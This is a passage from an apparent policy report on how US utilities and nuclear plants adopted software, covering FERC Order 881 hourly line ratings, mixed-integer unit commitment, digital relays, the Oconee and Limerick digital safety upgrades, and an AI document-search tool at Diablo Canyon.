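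CAISO was adapting the same OATI product. By January 2025 its control system could receive hourly ratings, but it lacked market software that could use them. None of the six early finishers is a regional system operator, so none had to feed the ratings into a regional market that sets prices for hundreds of companies. Most of the time went into connecting the calculation to older programs that other people's money depends on, and the calculation itself was evidently not the obstacle.

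An AI system that produced better forecasts or ratings would still need the same connections. AI that writes code might shorten some of the delays, particularly the wait for vendors in New England and California. It would help less in New York, which has to replace a platform before building on the new one, and least with owners' checks that the ratings in a database match the equipment on the poles.

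### How PJM changed one number

PJM should have had the easiest job. When it announced the change, it noted that it had used temperature-adjusted ratings for years, along with separate values for day and night. *FERC Order 881 Conforming Manual Changes* (Nice, 2026) described the new method to PJM's members as "functionally still very similar" to the old one. The change still took almost four years from the first plan.

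Under the old method, PJM kept a table of limits for each piece of equipment at different temperatures, and its operators chose which column applied. The new tables run from −55°F to 130°F in steps of five degrees, with day and night values for each. PJM divided its territory into 47 regions, each with a single weather forecast, according to T&D World's *PJM Implements Ambient-Air Adjusted Transmission Line Ratings Under FERC Order 881*. Every hour, its software now looks up a limit for every line for each hour of the next ten days. For dates further ahead, it uses twelve monthly ratings.

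In FERC's example, a company has 1,000 lines and four types of rating, one normal and three for emergencies of different lengths. Calculating each rating for each of the next 240 hours would create 960,000 new records every hour. The order requires companies to keep these records for five years, which would mean storing about 42 billion, although FERC allows companies to find a more compact method.

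PJM also had to decide which rating to use when several apply. A manual override takes priority, followed by temporary ratings for special conditions, ratings for equipment that temperature doesn't affect, dynamic ratings, manual changes to the assumed weather, and finally the ordinary hourly value. People no longer have to choose the limit as the weather changes, but they can still overrule the software.

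The final switch took four months. Le (2026), in *FERC-881*, gives the steps:

- On 5 November 2025, line owners stopped testing the new tables in PJM's practice system. PJM also began offering them a live feed of the temperatures it was using.
- By 10 December, every owner had to have final data in the practice system. PJM's engineers then began loading it into the control system.
- Until the switch, owners kept two sets of tables, the old one for live operations and the new one for practice. Whenever they changed the first, they had to copy the change to the second, at least every week or two.
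- On 4 March 2026, PJM moved to the new tables and owners could drop the old ones.

Le's checklist covered the ratings database, the control system, the calculation of spare capacity for sale, reliability studies, weather tools, the markets and staff training. Three vendors took part. PJM also had to revise two operating manuals and take them through its committees, but Nice notes that their text had not changed since early 2025, so the rules were ready more than a year before the software and data were.

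### The cost of waiting

The largest published estimate comes from MISO's region. In his statement accompanying FERC's approval of MISO's extension, Rosner cited the market monitor's finding that customers paid an extra half a billion dollars between 2023 and 2024 because MISO lacked temperature-adjusted ratings and emergency ratings. The figure therefore covers more than the hourly adjustment.

The monitor's earlier estimates were lower. It had put the benefit of the two improvements together at $98 million in 2019 and $114 million in 2020, and the benefit of temperature adjustment alone at $66.5 million and $49 million. An average of $250 million a year is more than twice either combined figure, and the rise may be due to congestion, which varies a lot from year to year.

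MISO's line owners disputed the method, saying that the monitor treated every line as adjustable, assumed that all owners used worst-case temperatures, and counted congestion from temporary outages that upgrades had since fixed. They also pointed out that only 10 per cent of MISO's nearly 10,000 facilities had been congested in the previous five years. The monitor replied that it had left out lines with identical summer and winter ratings and had inferred each owner's temperature assumption from local records. FERC sided with the monitor and thought its figures were probably too low. A few congested lines can account for most of the cost, so the small share of congested facilities matters less than it seems to.

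During a cold spell of a few days in February 2021, MISO's region ran up $773 million in congestion charges. The monitor had found that adjusted ratings typically save 5 to 8 per cent of congestion costs, which would be roughly $39 million to $62 million in this case. FERC thought the savings from that event alone might have exceeded the cost of adopting the ratings in the region.

All of the half billion arose before the July 2025 deadline, so it doesn't include the cost of the extension. If customers kept paying at the same rate until the end of 2028, they would pay about $870 million more. That is a rough upper figure, since MISO could finish early or introduce the ratings in stages. Waiting costs far less in New England, where voltage and stability cause most of the congestion. ISO New England expected savings of at most $5 million to $10 million a year.

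### Which delays bought safety

Checking the ratings took time. The spare capacity that a static rating leaves on most days also covers other mistakes, such as assuming more wind than there is. An hourly rating uses up that margin, so an error that was harmless before can overload a line. Bonneville told FERC that it would have to assume less wind for this reason, which would lower some of its ratings. California's line owners asked for time to "closely scrutinize and validate" their numbers, which would guard against the same danger.

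The work on California's automatic protection schemes probably improved safety too. A scheme whose threshold no longer matches the line's rating may disconnect a healthy line or leave an overloaded one in service. Testing in New England also had a clear purpose once the first version of the portal turned out to have bugs.

Waiting for the vendors to deliver did not help anyone learn whether ambient-adjusted ratings were safe, because American Electric Power, Exelon and the Texas utilities had answered that question years earlier. New York's delay is harder to classify. It was sensible to replace the control system first, because doing so before its support runs out protects the grid, but the years that follow are mostly construction time.

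Delay can also make the grid less safe, because the days when a static rating is too high are often the days of highest demand. MISO's extension covers most of the summer of 2025 and the three summers after it. Owners can lower a rating by hand, but only if somebody notices the problem in time.

Some of the wait was probably avoidable. MISO had told FERC that it could use the new ratings in its real-time market within a year but would need longer for its day-ahead market and planning processes. FERC had also dropped its plan to start with the congested lines, where the most money was at stake. When the software for part of the work ran late, FERC gave MISO an extension for all of it. Rosner agreed to the extension because he accepted that the delays were "industry-wide and beyond its control", but he asked MISO to introduce whatever parts it could sooner.

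Dynamic ratings are further behind. FERC declined to require them in 2021 for lack of evidence. It noted that some operators' software couldn't accept limits that changed often, and that this might be one reason so few owners used dynamic ratings. The order therefore required operators to build systems that can take hourly updates from any owner who wants to send them. In June 2024 FERC proposed requiring dynamic ratings, but in March 2026 that was still a proposal.

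## Forecasting, market scheduling and protective relays: where software was accepted

Hourly line ratings needed an order from FERC, but the industry adopted some other software without one. In the 1990s dozens of utilities began forecasting demand with neural networks, the forerunners of the machine learning products they buy now. Between 2004 and 2015 all six system operators subject to that order replaced the mathematical method they use to choose which power plants run. Since the 1980s utilities have also replaced mechanical relays, which disconnect faulty equipment, with microprocessor-based ones.

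The amount of authority given to software doesn't explain why it was easier to adopt for forecasting, market scheduling and protective relays. Staff can ignore a forecast, but a relay trips a line in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene.

### Neural networks for the next day's demand

Large power stations can take many hours to start, so a utility has to estimate today how much electricity its customers will use tomorrow. If the estimate is too low, the utility has to buy power or start expensive plants at short notice, and if it is too high, the utility pays for plants it doesn't need. Weather causes much of the day-to-day change in demand, but the relationship isn't linear, because people use more electricity on both very cold and very hot days.

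A neural network can follow that kind of curve. McMenamin and Monforte (1998), in *Short Term Energy Forecasting with Neural Networks*, explained the method to economists as a flexible nonlinear equation that one can fit with nonlinear least squares. A very small network with temperature T as its only input would be

Demand = b0 + b1·S(a1 + c1T) + b2·S(a2 + c2T), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

S rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If c1 is negative and c2 is positive, one term grows as the air gets colder and the other as it gets hotter, so the sum is high in both very cold and very hot weather. "Training" means adjusting the a, b and c values until the equation matches past demand. Real networks have more inputs and many more terms.

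EPRI hired Southern Methodist University in Dallas to build such a forecaster, ANNSTLF (artificial neural network short-term load forecaster). EPRI's *Hourly load forecasting using artificial neural networks* explains how it worked. The utility trained it on past hourly demand and weather, and each day staff entered the previous day's figures and an hourly forecast of temperature and humidity. If they had only the expected high and low, a companion network estimated the hourly values. Separate groups of networks tracked weekly, daily and hourly patterns. The program combined their results and continually adjusted to its latest errors. It forecast demand for each of the next 168 hours, with errors of 2 to 4 per cent. For a utility expecting demand of 5,000 megawatts, that is 100 to 200 megawatts, about the output of a small power station.

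*An adaptive modular artificial neural network hourly load forecaster* reports that 20 American utilities had installed the load-forecasting program by 1995 and that several were using it on-line. *ANNSTLF*, which covers the first two versions, gives 32 users in the United States and Canada. The program had 35 users by November 1998, when Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam (1998) described the third version in *ANNSTLF-Artificial Neural Network Short-Term Load Forecaster* and wrote of its "wide acceptance".

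These figures come from people who developed the program, and the utilities that installed it evidently did not always rely on it. McMenamin and Monforte wrote in the same year that utilities were only "beginning" to use neural networks for day-ahead forecasts. Thirty-five companies is a small share of an industry with thousands of utilities, although many of the small ones buy their power and need an hourly forecast less. Still, most of the 35 had adopted a new kind of machine learning within a few years of its development, when few other industries used neural networks in daily work.

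A forecast has no effect on the grid until somebody acts on it. PJM's *Scheduling Operations Manual* (2001) lists load-forecasting algorithms among the tools that "assist" its scheduling staff, who could compare many scenarios before choosing one. This is closest to planning on the four-level scale of use, though it looks days rather than years ahead.

Several things made ANNSTLF easy to accept. It forecast the load for every hour, and the utility could measure each forecast's error within a day or so. A sceptical manager could run it beside the old method for a season and compare the errors. It ran on an ordinary PC under MS-DOS, so a utility that disliked it could stop using it. EPRI had also paid for the development, so no single company had to justify the whole cost to its commission.

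### Expert systems in the control room

In the same years, engineers were building another kind of artificial intelligence, the expert system, for the control room. An expert system applies rules that its developers have collected from experienced people. Its usual task was to deal with alarms. A serious fault can set off many alarms at once, and the operator has to work out which event caused the rest while deciding how to restore power. One system for Portuguese control centres analysed the alarm lists and gave explanations, so it could also teach new operators.

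Control-room expert systems had more difficulty gaining acceptance. CIGRE's *Knowledge based applications in SCADA/EMS* (1999) reports that many of the "intelligent applications" in working control centres were there for testing and development. "Many" is imprecise, and some expert systems may well have reached daily service. Still, the contrast with ANNSTLF is striking, because the control-room systems had been under development for at least as long and addressed a real problem for operators.

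Potential buyers of expert systems may not have been sure what they were getting. In 1993 a group of two dozen specialists thought it necessary to define an expert system by what it does rather than what it is. Their paper, *Exploring user requirements of expert systems in power system operation and control* (Kiss, Songtis and colleagues, 1993), also assessed the costs and benefits of adopting one.

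The larger problem was probably that nobody could score the advice. A forecaster makes 24 predictions a day, while a control room may go months without the kind of emergency an alarm system is for. When one comes, the operator has minutes to decide whether to trust the advice, and people may still disagree afterwards about what the operator should have done. Somebody also has to revise the rules whenever the grid changes, whereas a utility can retrain a neural network on new data. Synchrophasor displays later met similar reluctance in control rooms.

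### Choosing which plants run: an example with two plants

Every day a system operator has to decide which power plants to switch on, for how long and at what output. Engineers call this unit commitment. It would be simple if the operator could just use the plants with the cheapest electricity first, but starting a plant also costs money. Suppose that demand will be 60 megawatts for one hour and that two plants are available:

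| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting | $2,000 | $400 |
| Cost per megawatt-hour | $20 | $40 |
| Maximum output | 100 MW | 80 MW |

Plant A's electricity is cheaper per unit, but running the plant would cost $2,000 + 60 × $20 = $3,200. Running Plant B would cost $400 + 60 × $40 = $2,800, so the operator should run Plant B.

Most operators used to solve the problem by Lagrangian relaxation. The program sets aside the requirement that supply equal demand and tries a price for electricity instead. It calculates whether each plant would be profitable at that price, considering each plant separately, then raises or lowers the price to bring total output closer to demand. In this example, neither plant is profitable below $40. Just above $40, Plant A is profitable at its full 100 megawatts, and above $45 both plants are, so no price gives an output of 60 megawatts. The program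 therefore needs an extra rule to produce a workable schedule. An obvious one is to keep Plant A and turn it down to 60 megawatts, which wastes $400.

Mixed-integer programming treats each on-or-off choice as a variable that must be either 0 or 1. The solver first ignores that restriction and lets a plant be partly on. Switching on 60 per cent of Plant A would cost 0.6 × $2,000 + 60 × $20 = $2,400, and no real schedule can cost less than this. The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If Plant A is on, the cost is at least $3,200. If it is off, Plant B has to supply everything, which costs $2,800. These cases cover every possibility, so the solver has proved that using Plant B is cheapest.

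Real problems are far too large to finish in this way. A test case modelled on PJM in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment* (Eldridge and O'Neill, 2018) had 24,264 yes-or-no variables for a single day, even without the transmission network. Operators therefore stop the solver early and check the "MIP gap", the percentage difference between the cost of the best schedule so far and the lowest cost still possible. In the example, Plant B's schedule has a gap of 17 per cent ($2,800 against $2,400) before the solver splits the problem and zero afterwards.

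Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott, who built and introduced the method at PJM, considered a gap of 0.1 per cent acceptable for the day-ahead market. They wrote that power companies review each result, and that a schedule even 1 per cent worse than the best would not withstand that review. PJM's older program could not calculate such a gap.

The gap also means that an operator can trust the schedule without understanding how the solver found it. The software provides a limit on how wrong its answer can be, at least for the costs and constraints the operator has entered, even though many people in the industry regard it as a black box. Expert systems provided no comparable limit for their diagnoses, and language models provide none for their advice.

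### From academic method to standard practice

Mixed-integer programming was old by the time system operators adopted it. After fuel prices rose sharply, EPRI sponsored a project to use it for daily scheduling, building on a program for the New York Power Pool. But a 1989 EPRI report dismissed the method as "theoretically complicated and computationally cumbersome" (quoted by Eldridge and O'Neill). That was fair at the time, because Lagrangian relaxation was long the only practical way to solve a problem as large as a system operator's (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren).

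Better solvers changed that, even on the same hardware. In *Modeling and Computational Enhancements for Efficient Transformation* (2010), Richard O'Neill, then FERC's chief economic adviser, published timings for one week-long scheduling problem. The 1998 version of the commercial solver CPLEX had not solved it after 8,000 seconds, the 1999 version took 907 seconds, and the 2007 version took 103.

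PJM switched first because its old scheduling method was nearing the limit of what it could handle. It had scheduled about 500 generating units a few years earlier, but was on course to schedule more than 1,100 and expected its market to more than double in size. It began talks with software vendors in late 2002 and put the new program into service in August 2004, less than two years later, whereas Xcel's control system in Minnesota took three times as long.

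The old program already used linear programming to set the plants' output, so the developers could keep most of it and let users run both methods on identical data. In one day-ahead case with 885 units, the two schedules' reported costs differed by only 0.003 per cent. In a seven-day reliability study, the new method's schedule cost $99.9 million and the old one's $119.0 million. Streiffert and colleagues admitted that the second result was unusual and that a better version of the old method might have avoided it. Because two of the three worked for the vendor, this admission is more persuasive than their praise for the new method.

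The other operators followed over the next eleven years. Most of the estimates below come from a 2011 FERC staff report, as summarised by Niazi (2012), in *Benefits of Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, a presentation to NYISO's members:

| System operator | Start of mixed-integer scheduling | Estimated annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | August 2004 for the day-ahead market, 2006 for real time | $60 million, then another $100 million |
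| MISO | 2008 | No separate estimate |
| CAISO | April 2009 | $27 million, or $52 million after it tightened the gap |
| NYISO | Planned for 2014 | $3.5 million in 342 days of tests |
| ISO New England | Between 2010 and 2015 | No estimate |
| SPP | 2015 | $103 million, including other improvements |

*Future Transmission Planning* (O'Neill, 2020) gives SPP's date and describes SPP as the last to switch. Half of the six operators had adopted the method about ten years after the 1999 version of CPLEX, and all of them had after sixteen. The method therefore spread slowly even among six operators, although a single organisation could adopt it quickly. Utilities can be slow to adopt software as a sector even when a particular company is not.

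Estimates of the total saving vary widely. O'Neill, Cain and colleagues (2013), in *Solving the economic power dispatch and related problems more efficiently (and reliably)*, put it at over $500 million for 2011 and projected more than $1 billion for 2015. In 2020 O'Neill, who had spent years urging operators to adopt the method, gave a figure of about $5 billion a year on a slide with no calculation. The figures for PJM and California in the table add up to $212 million, so the 2011 total is plausible once one allows for MISO, but the operators' own estimates do not support $5 billion.

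Even the lowest estimate could justify the purchase. NYISO expected to spend about $4 million, which the day-ahead savings in its tests would repay in about 13 months. Its members still asked for more justification in September 2012, eight years after PJM had switched. They had some reason to hesitate, because the new method found a cheaper schedule on only 67 per cent of the days tested. Niazi replied that the solver had not been tuned for the tests, which also left out real-time savings. The method could also represent gas plants with several turbines more accurately. One such plant could offer power at about $27 per megawatt-hour with three turbines running, but the old software modelled only one way of running it and would have priced the same power at $31.

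FERC's role was to encourage operators to consider new programs, a policy described in *Increasing Efficiency through Improved Software*, and FERC (2026) was still inviting people to its software conference in June of this year. Replacing a solver also needed much less cooperation than hourly line ratings, because a system operator could do it without waiting for dozens of line owners to build databases and check equipment on the poles. Cheaper schedules didn't reduce the operators' own profits either, because system operators don't earn profits.

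### The best schedule can still cost somebody money

When Ireland's electricity market opened in November 2007, its vendor's software included solvers for both Lagrangian relaxation and the newer mixed-integer programming. EirGrid & SONI's *Solver Choice in the SEM* (2010) explains that the market used Lagrangian relaxation because it was "proven", and kept mixed-integer programming as a backup. The two companies, which run the grids in the Republic and Northern Ireland, were already using mixed-integer programming to plan the physical operation of the island's power stations, but were more conservative about the program that determined who got paid.

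Their study of 170 trading days shows why participants might care. The newer method lowered production costs in over 83 per cent of cases but raised the cost to consumers in over 57 per cent. This can happen because the software minimises the total cost of generation, and a later step sets the price. If the cheaper schedule produces a higher market price, every generator receives that price and consumers pay more. The companies didn't conclude that the newer method would always raise consumers' costs, and they found that the older method's schedules were also very good.

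American studies found a related problem. Eldridge and O'Neill compared the first 50 schedules that a solver found for their PJM-sized case with the best possible one. Under standard pricing, switching schedules moved an average of 4.5 per cent of the system's cost between consumers and generators, and 18 per cent in one case. Two schedules can have nearly the same total cost, as measured by the MIP gap, while a particular power station earns a good profit under one and nothing under the other. The method used before mixed-integer programming had this problem too, and a different way of setting prices reduced the average shift to 0.19 per cent.

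People can still overrule the schedule. FERC (2018) ordered operators to publish a monthly list of the plants their staff committed by hand, with the reason for each. But *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems* (2019) reports that MISO's staff have only three or four hours to produce a schedule after the bids arrive. Nobody can check thousands of choices one by one in that time. The software is formally advisory, but in practice it determines most of the schedule, and staff make exceptions.

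### Relays that act before anyone can intervene

Some grid software has full authority to act without an operator. Every high-voltage grid uses protective relays, which measure the current and voltage on equipment such as power lines and generators. When the readings indicate a fault, the relay signals a circuit breaker to cut the equipment off. It has to respond within milliseconds, because the current in a short circuit can wreck equipment or start a fire long before an operator could read an alarm.

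Relays could open circuit breakers without an operator's approval before they contained any software. In an electromechanical relay, current flows through a coil, and the magnetic force moves a disc or an arm until it closes a contact. A microprocessor relay samples the current and voltage many times in each cycle and compares values calculated from them with limits set by an engineer. When a utility replaced one with the other, it moved a decision between machines without taking any authority from operators. Letting software take over a person's decision is a larger change, so the history of relays is weaker evidence that utilities would accept it.

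Digital relays went on sale in the 1980s. A 2006 survey of 112 North American utilities, reported by Electric Energy Online, found that their share of installed relays in the United States ranged from 31 per cent for those protecting substation busbars (the conductors that connect several lines) to 65 per cent for those on small generators. T&D World's *Mid-2009 Global Protective Relay Market Study Completed* put the share at more than half for both generators and transmission lines. Digital relays therefore took more than twenty years to reach half, longer than smart meters did.

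Most of that delay was due to the long life of the old equipment. By 2006 utilities were choosing digital models for nearly all purchases, and electromechanical units made up 2 to 18 per cent of purchases in the categories where they survived. T&D World's *A Researcher's Perspective on the North American Protective Relay Marketplace* describes a later survey in which utilities estimated that on average 44 per cent of their relays had been in service for more than 15 years. If they replaced an equal number every year, this would imply a working life of about 27 years. Utilities also seem to have been more willing than factories and commercial sites to replace their old relays with digital ones.

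Testing made the new relays easier to trust. Technicians can isolate a relay from the breaker, feed it the currents and voltages of a simulated fault, and time its response. They can also simulate a heavy but harmless load to check that the relay doesn't send a trip signal. Between tests, a microprocessor relay monitors itself, which gave buyers a clear safety gain along with the new software. With older relays, according to Electric Energy Online, a utility might not discover that one had failed until it didn't respond to a fault.

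A utility could also start with one relay on one line and go back to the old type if the new one performed poorly. It could recover the cost more easily than that of many software programs, because a relay, including its software, normally goes into the rate base.

A study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy identified microprocessor relays as the dominant source of unnecessary trips on power lines. This doesn't prove that they are less reliable than mechanical relays, since there may just be more of them. Incorrect settings were the leading cause of the unnecessary trips, including those by microprocessor relays, so the relay often worked as it was set, but the settings were wrong for that line. A utility that gives AI a narrow control task would face the same problem, because testing the program thoroughly doesn't help if an engineer then enters the wrong limit.

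Relays that each work correctly can still spread an outage together. Rick Sergel, then president of NERC, listed protection system performance among the contributors to the 2003 blackout, according to Electricity Forum's *NERC launches initiative to address outages*. Cutting off an overloaded line protects that line, but its power then flows through others, which may overload and trip in turn. A technician with a test set can check how one relay responds to one fault, but predicting how thousands of relays will respond to each other requires a model of the whole grid. An AI system that adjusted relay settings across a region would also need to be tested on such a model.

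## Nuclear plants: slow digital safety systems, fast document assistants

A reactor protection system is a nuclear plant's equivalent of the protective relay. It automatically shuts the reactor down if a measurement passes a fixed limit. Utilities switched to buying digital relays years ago, but reactors are far behind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026), which licenses and inspects American reactors, reported in January that much of the operating fleet still relies on analogue controls.

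But staff at one California plant were using a generative AI tool about five months after its owner announced it. The tool searches documents and is not connected to the reactor's controls.

### Four channels and one shared fault

At Oconee, Duke Energy's three-reactor plant in South Carolina, the digital protection system has four channels, each with its own sensors and power supply, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If any two channels detect a reading beyond its limit, the system inserts the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. It also inserts them if it loses power. A companion system responds to accidents, for example by injecting cooling water, when two of its three channels agree.

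Spare channels work well against faults that strike one channel at a time. Suppose that each of the four has a 1 per cent chance of failing when the reactor needs it, and that the failures are independent. Two working channels are enough, so the shutdown fails only if three or four channels fail:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 0.000004, where p = 0.01

That is about one in 250,000. But if 1% of a channel's failures came from a fault that all four share, the chance of all four failing together would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The shutdown would be about 25 times as likely to fail, and a fifth channel would hardly help, because it would contain the same fault.

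Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The concern predates digital controls and already existed in early 1969, according to NRC guidance. Software makes such a failure harder to rule out because four copies of a program contain the same mistake from the first day, whereas mechanical parts tend to wear out at different times. The mistake may matter only under a combination of readings that nobody thought to test. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, in the NRC's experience, careful quality control during development does not reliably prevent such faults, even in software built to a very high standard. An older EPRI report calls the problem an unsettled technical and regulatory issue.

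One defence is a second system of a different design. British regulators required a hard-wired backup at the Sizewell B plant, and Finland's regulator required one at Olkiluoto 3.

### Oconee: eight years to the first reactor

Duke began replacing Oconee's analogue controls in 1998, after weak points in them had caused unplanned shutdowns. By 2008 it had converted eight systems, including the main turbine controls and the drives that move the control rods. The programme targeted non-safety controls, which run the plant day to day but aren't relied on in an accident. Software therefore ran much of the plant, while the safety equipment that could shut it down was mostly analogue.

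Converting the protection system took longer. In 2000 the NRC had approved Teleperm XS, a digital platform made by the French company Areva, for safety uses in general. Duke's management approved the Oconee project in 2003, and Duke applied to the NRC in 2006. It withdrew that application because Areva was still designing the plant's software and hardware and the NRC wanted to review final documents. Duke applied again in January 2008 and won approval two years later, after 142 document submissions, two rounds of questions and four audits.

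*Implementation Phase of the Digital I&C Upgrade to Oconee Nuclear Station* (Ray, 2011) gives Duke's installation dates, one per reactor, as April 2011, April 2012 and October 2013. The American Nuclear Society later reported that Duke had finished the first reactor and would convert the next in 2012.

H.M. Hashemian, the engineer who wrote the account in Nuclear Engineering International, blames the slow review mostly on Duke and Areva. They hadn't followed the NRC's long-standing guidance on checking software, and they gave the NRC too little information to judge their alternatives. Areva wanted to test the software with its own simulation tool, which the NRC had never reviewed. The NRC refused to accept that as a substitute for the usual testing but eventually accepted factory tests of the equipment. Areva had also changed Teleperm since 2000, so the companies had to describe every change.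 During the review, the NRC was issuing new guidance and Duke was adopting new fire-protection rules, which were harder to combine with the digital project than Duke had expected.

By then France, Germany, Japan and at least four other countries already had all-digital protection systems in operation. American caution still had some basis, since more experienced regulators shared the NRC's concern. In late 2009 regulators in France, Britain and Finland questioned whether Teleperm's systems were truly independent of one another.

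### Limerick: a longer review the second time

Few owners followed Duke. An NRC spokesman quoted in POWER's *Note on the Oconee Top Plant* said Oconee's system was the first complete one of its kind at an American commercial plant, though many other plants had converted parts of their controls. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) argues that the industry and the NRC had since removed most of the barriers, partly through a streamlined review. Owners still held back because each saw regulatory and financial risk in being the first to use that review for a reactor protection system.

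Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, took the risk of installing a digital safety system at Limerick, its two-reactor plant near Philadelphia. Westinghouse (2021) announced the contract with Exelon Generation, as Constellation was then called, in October 2021. The Department of Energy agreed to contribute $50 million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC OKs I&C upgrade for Limerick*. The new system replaces five sets of analogue controls, including those for shutdown and emergency cooling.

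| | Oconee | Limerick |
|---|---|---|
| Company commits to the project | 2003 | October 2021 |
| First application | 2006, later withdrawn | September 2022 |
| Second application | January 2008 | September 2023, to correct the first |
| NRC approval | January 2010 | January 2026 |
| First reactor converted | 2011 | Planned for spring 2027 |

Limerick's review took three years and three months, compared with two years for Oconee's second application, even though Limerick's process was supposed to be faster. The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) lists 30 supplementary letters from Constellation, the applicant. One letter replaced the whole application because Constellation had left proprietary text in the public version. This correction did not improve safety, but it probably added little time to the review, since the NRC already had nearly the same content.

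A question about common-cause failure was harder to settle. In March 2025, two and a half years after the application, Constellation met the NRC to discuss whether a hidden design defect could disable the modules that connect the protection system to the plant's equipment, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025). They met again in June to review revised draft answers. This part of the delay was spent checking the risk created by using four identical channels.

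Limerick will also have a backup, a second digital system on a different platform that can perform some of the same protective functions (Schumacher, 2024, *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*). The project will automate some safety-system operations that operators now perform themselves, so software will take over some control from people as well as from older machines.

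The NRC was more flexible than it had been with Duke in 2006. It approved the system before Constellation had finished testing whether critical hardware could withstand earthquakes, harsh conditions and electromagnetic interference. Unit 1's licence requires the company to complete those tests before restarting the reactor with the new system.

Constellation plans to install the equipment while the reactors are shut down for refuelling. Unit 1 had a refuelling outage in spring 2026, but Constellation (2026) mentioned only cooling towers and generator parts in its description of the work, not the protection system. Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026), dated July, still describes the installation as a future event. Constellation's slides for the NRC schedule it for spring 2027 at Unit 2. Unit 1 runs for 24 months between refuellings,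 so its installation would probably follow in 2028. A project that misses an outage by a few weeks may therefore have to wait two years for the next one.

Constellation (2026) puts the cost at $167 million and calls the project the first large-scale demonstration of a digital safety upgrade at an operating American plant. That is hard to reconcile with Oconee's earlier digital upgrade. The NRC claims only that no operating plant had previously received permission to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one.

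Schumacher's slides give an illustrative cost of $70 million to $120 million, based on a 2020 study, and a payback period of 12 to 15 years. Unit 1's licence expires in October 2044. Unless the NRC renews it again, a system installed in 2028 would have about 16 years to pay for itself, compared with 24 for one installed when the study appeared. Each year of delay therefore weakens the case for conversion at other ageing plants, and their owners may not get $50 million from the government.

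Constellation sells its power in competitive markets, so it has no captive customers to bill for the work. Yet its project needs more than five years to reach the first reactor, so monopoly can't be the only reason nuclear plants adopt safety software slowly.

### The search tool at Diablo Canyon

In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) reported that the tool was for document search and retrieval. It searches the plant's records management system, which executives described to Utility Dive as vast.

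PG&E planned to start using the tool in early 2025. According to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), it was in use by April, but only to help workers navigate technical documents. It runs on eight NVIDIA H100 processors delivered to the plant at the end of 2024. Keeping the computers on site presumably makes it easier to control who sees the plant's records.

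The five months from announcement to use exclude the time Atomic Canyon spent developing the tool, partly with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The figures for Oconee and Limerick also exclude the years Areva and Westinghouse spent on their platforms, so the contrast remains large.

It is less clear how much the tool helps. PG&E promised "significant cost savings" in an announcement that BenitoLink republished as *PG&E launches generative AI solution for nuclear energy sector at Diablo Canyon*, and executives told Utility Dive that the tool could dramatically reduce the time employees spend searching. These were predictions by the buyer and the seller. PG&E doesn't appear to have published any measured savings or the number of staff who use the tool.

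The tool was easy to install because PG&E didn't have to shut down a reactor or alter any safety equipment, workers who doubt an answer can open the original document, and the company can switch the tool off if it disappoints. In April 2025, Diablo Canyon was also due to begin decommissioning in 2029, so it could hardly recover the cost of a new protection system, but a search tool might pay for itself by then.

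The restriction to documents may not last. Executives at PG&E and Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct role in building and operating plants.

### How far such tools had spread by 2026

PG&E described its project as the first on-site use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant. The industry had used other kinds of AI in its offices earlier. In 2021 Exelon was already working to automate its corrective action programme, which staff use to report problems and track repairs, according to the agendas in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. NRC staff reported in a 2024 paper that the industry was using AI for some unregulated activities and wanted to use it for regulated ones.

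The 2025 and 2026 agendas show how widely interest had spread. TerraPower, which is developing a new type of reactor, presented a document search tool. Duke described AI support for the engineering work behind licence renewals, and Constellation discussed AI in its own engineering. In March 2026 EPRI reported on an industry-wide virtual assistant, while Southern Company and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, described a pilot of a tool called RegCheckr.

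Conference agendas are weak evidence of daily use, because companies with something to show are the most likely to speak. But they show that several of the largest operators were at least trying such tools within about eighteen months of the Diablo Canyon announcement. Nothing comparable happened in the sixteen years after Oconee's approval. AI for paperwork was also spreading at utilities without reactors.

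### The NRC's position on AI

The NRC now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of 29 September 2026. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the new term refers to the same technologies.

The NRC has changed its vocabulary more than its view of its rules. Between June 2023 and October 2024 it reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded that they were generally sufficient for AI but needed clarification in places. An NRC web page still gave that assessment in November 2026. Matt Dennis, the data scientist who leads the work, said in February 2025 that the agency was also considering more specific requirements, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

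Some of the gaps arise because the existing guidance was written for plants run by people. Nuclear Engineering International notes that several guides explain how to keep a control room habitable, with clean air and low radiation. If AI ran the plant without operators, the guidance might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead. AI systems may also need additional testing before they enter operation.

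The NRC's 2023 strategic plan includes a table of autonomy levels. Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) describes the draft version as a hierarchy based on how people and the system interact. The levels range from assisting a person's decision to deciding without human intervention, and resemble the four levels of use elsewhere on the grid. But the NRC called the table "notional" and presented it as a starting point for discussion. Plant owners can't yet look up which tests a system must pass at each level.

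The NRC's November 2026 account of its work on AI mentions no application to use AI in a safety function. But the agency has practiced part of the review that such an application would require. Its staff and two national laboratories did a preliminary safety analysis of machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment, and the staff presented a draft report in March 2026.

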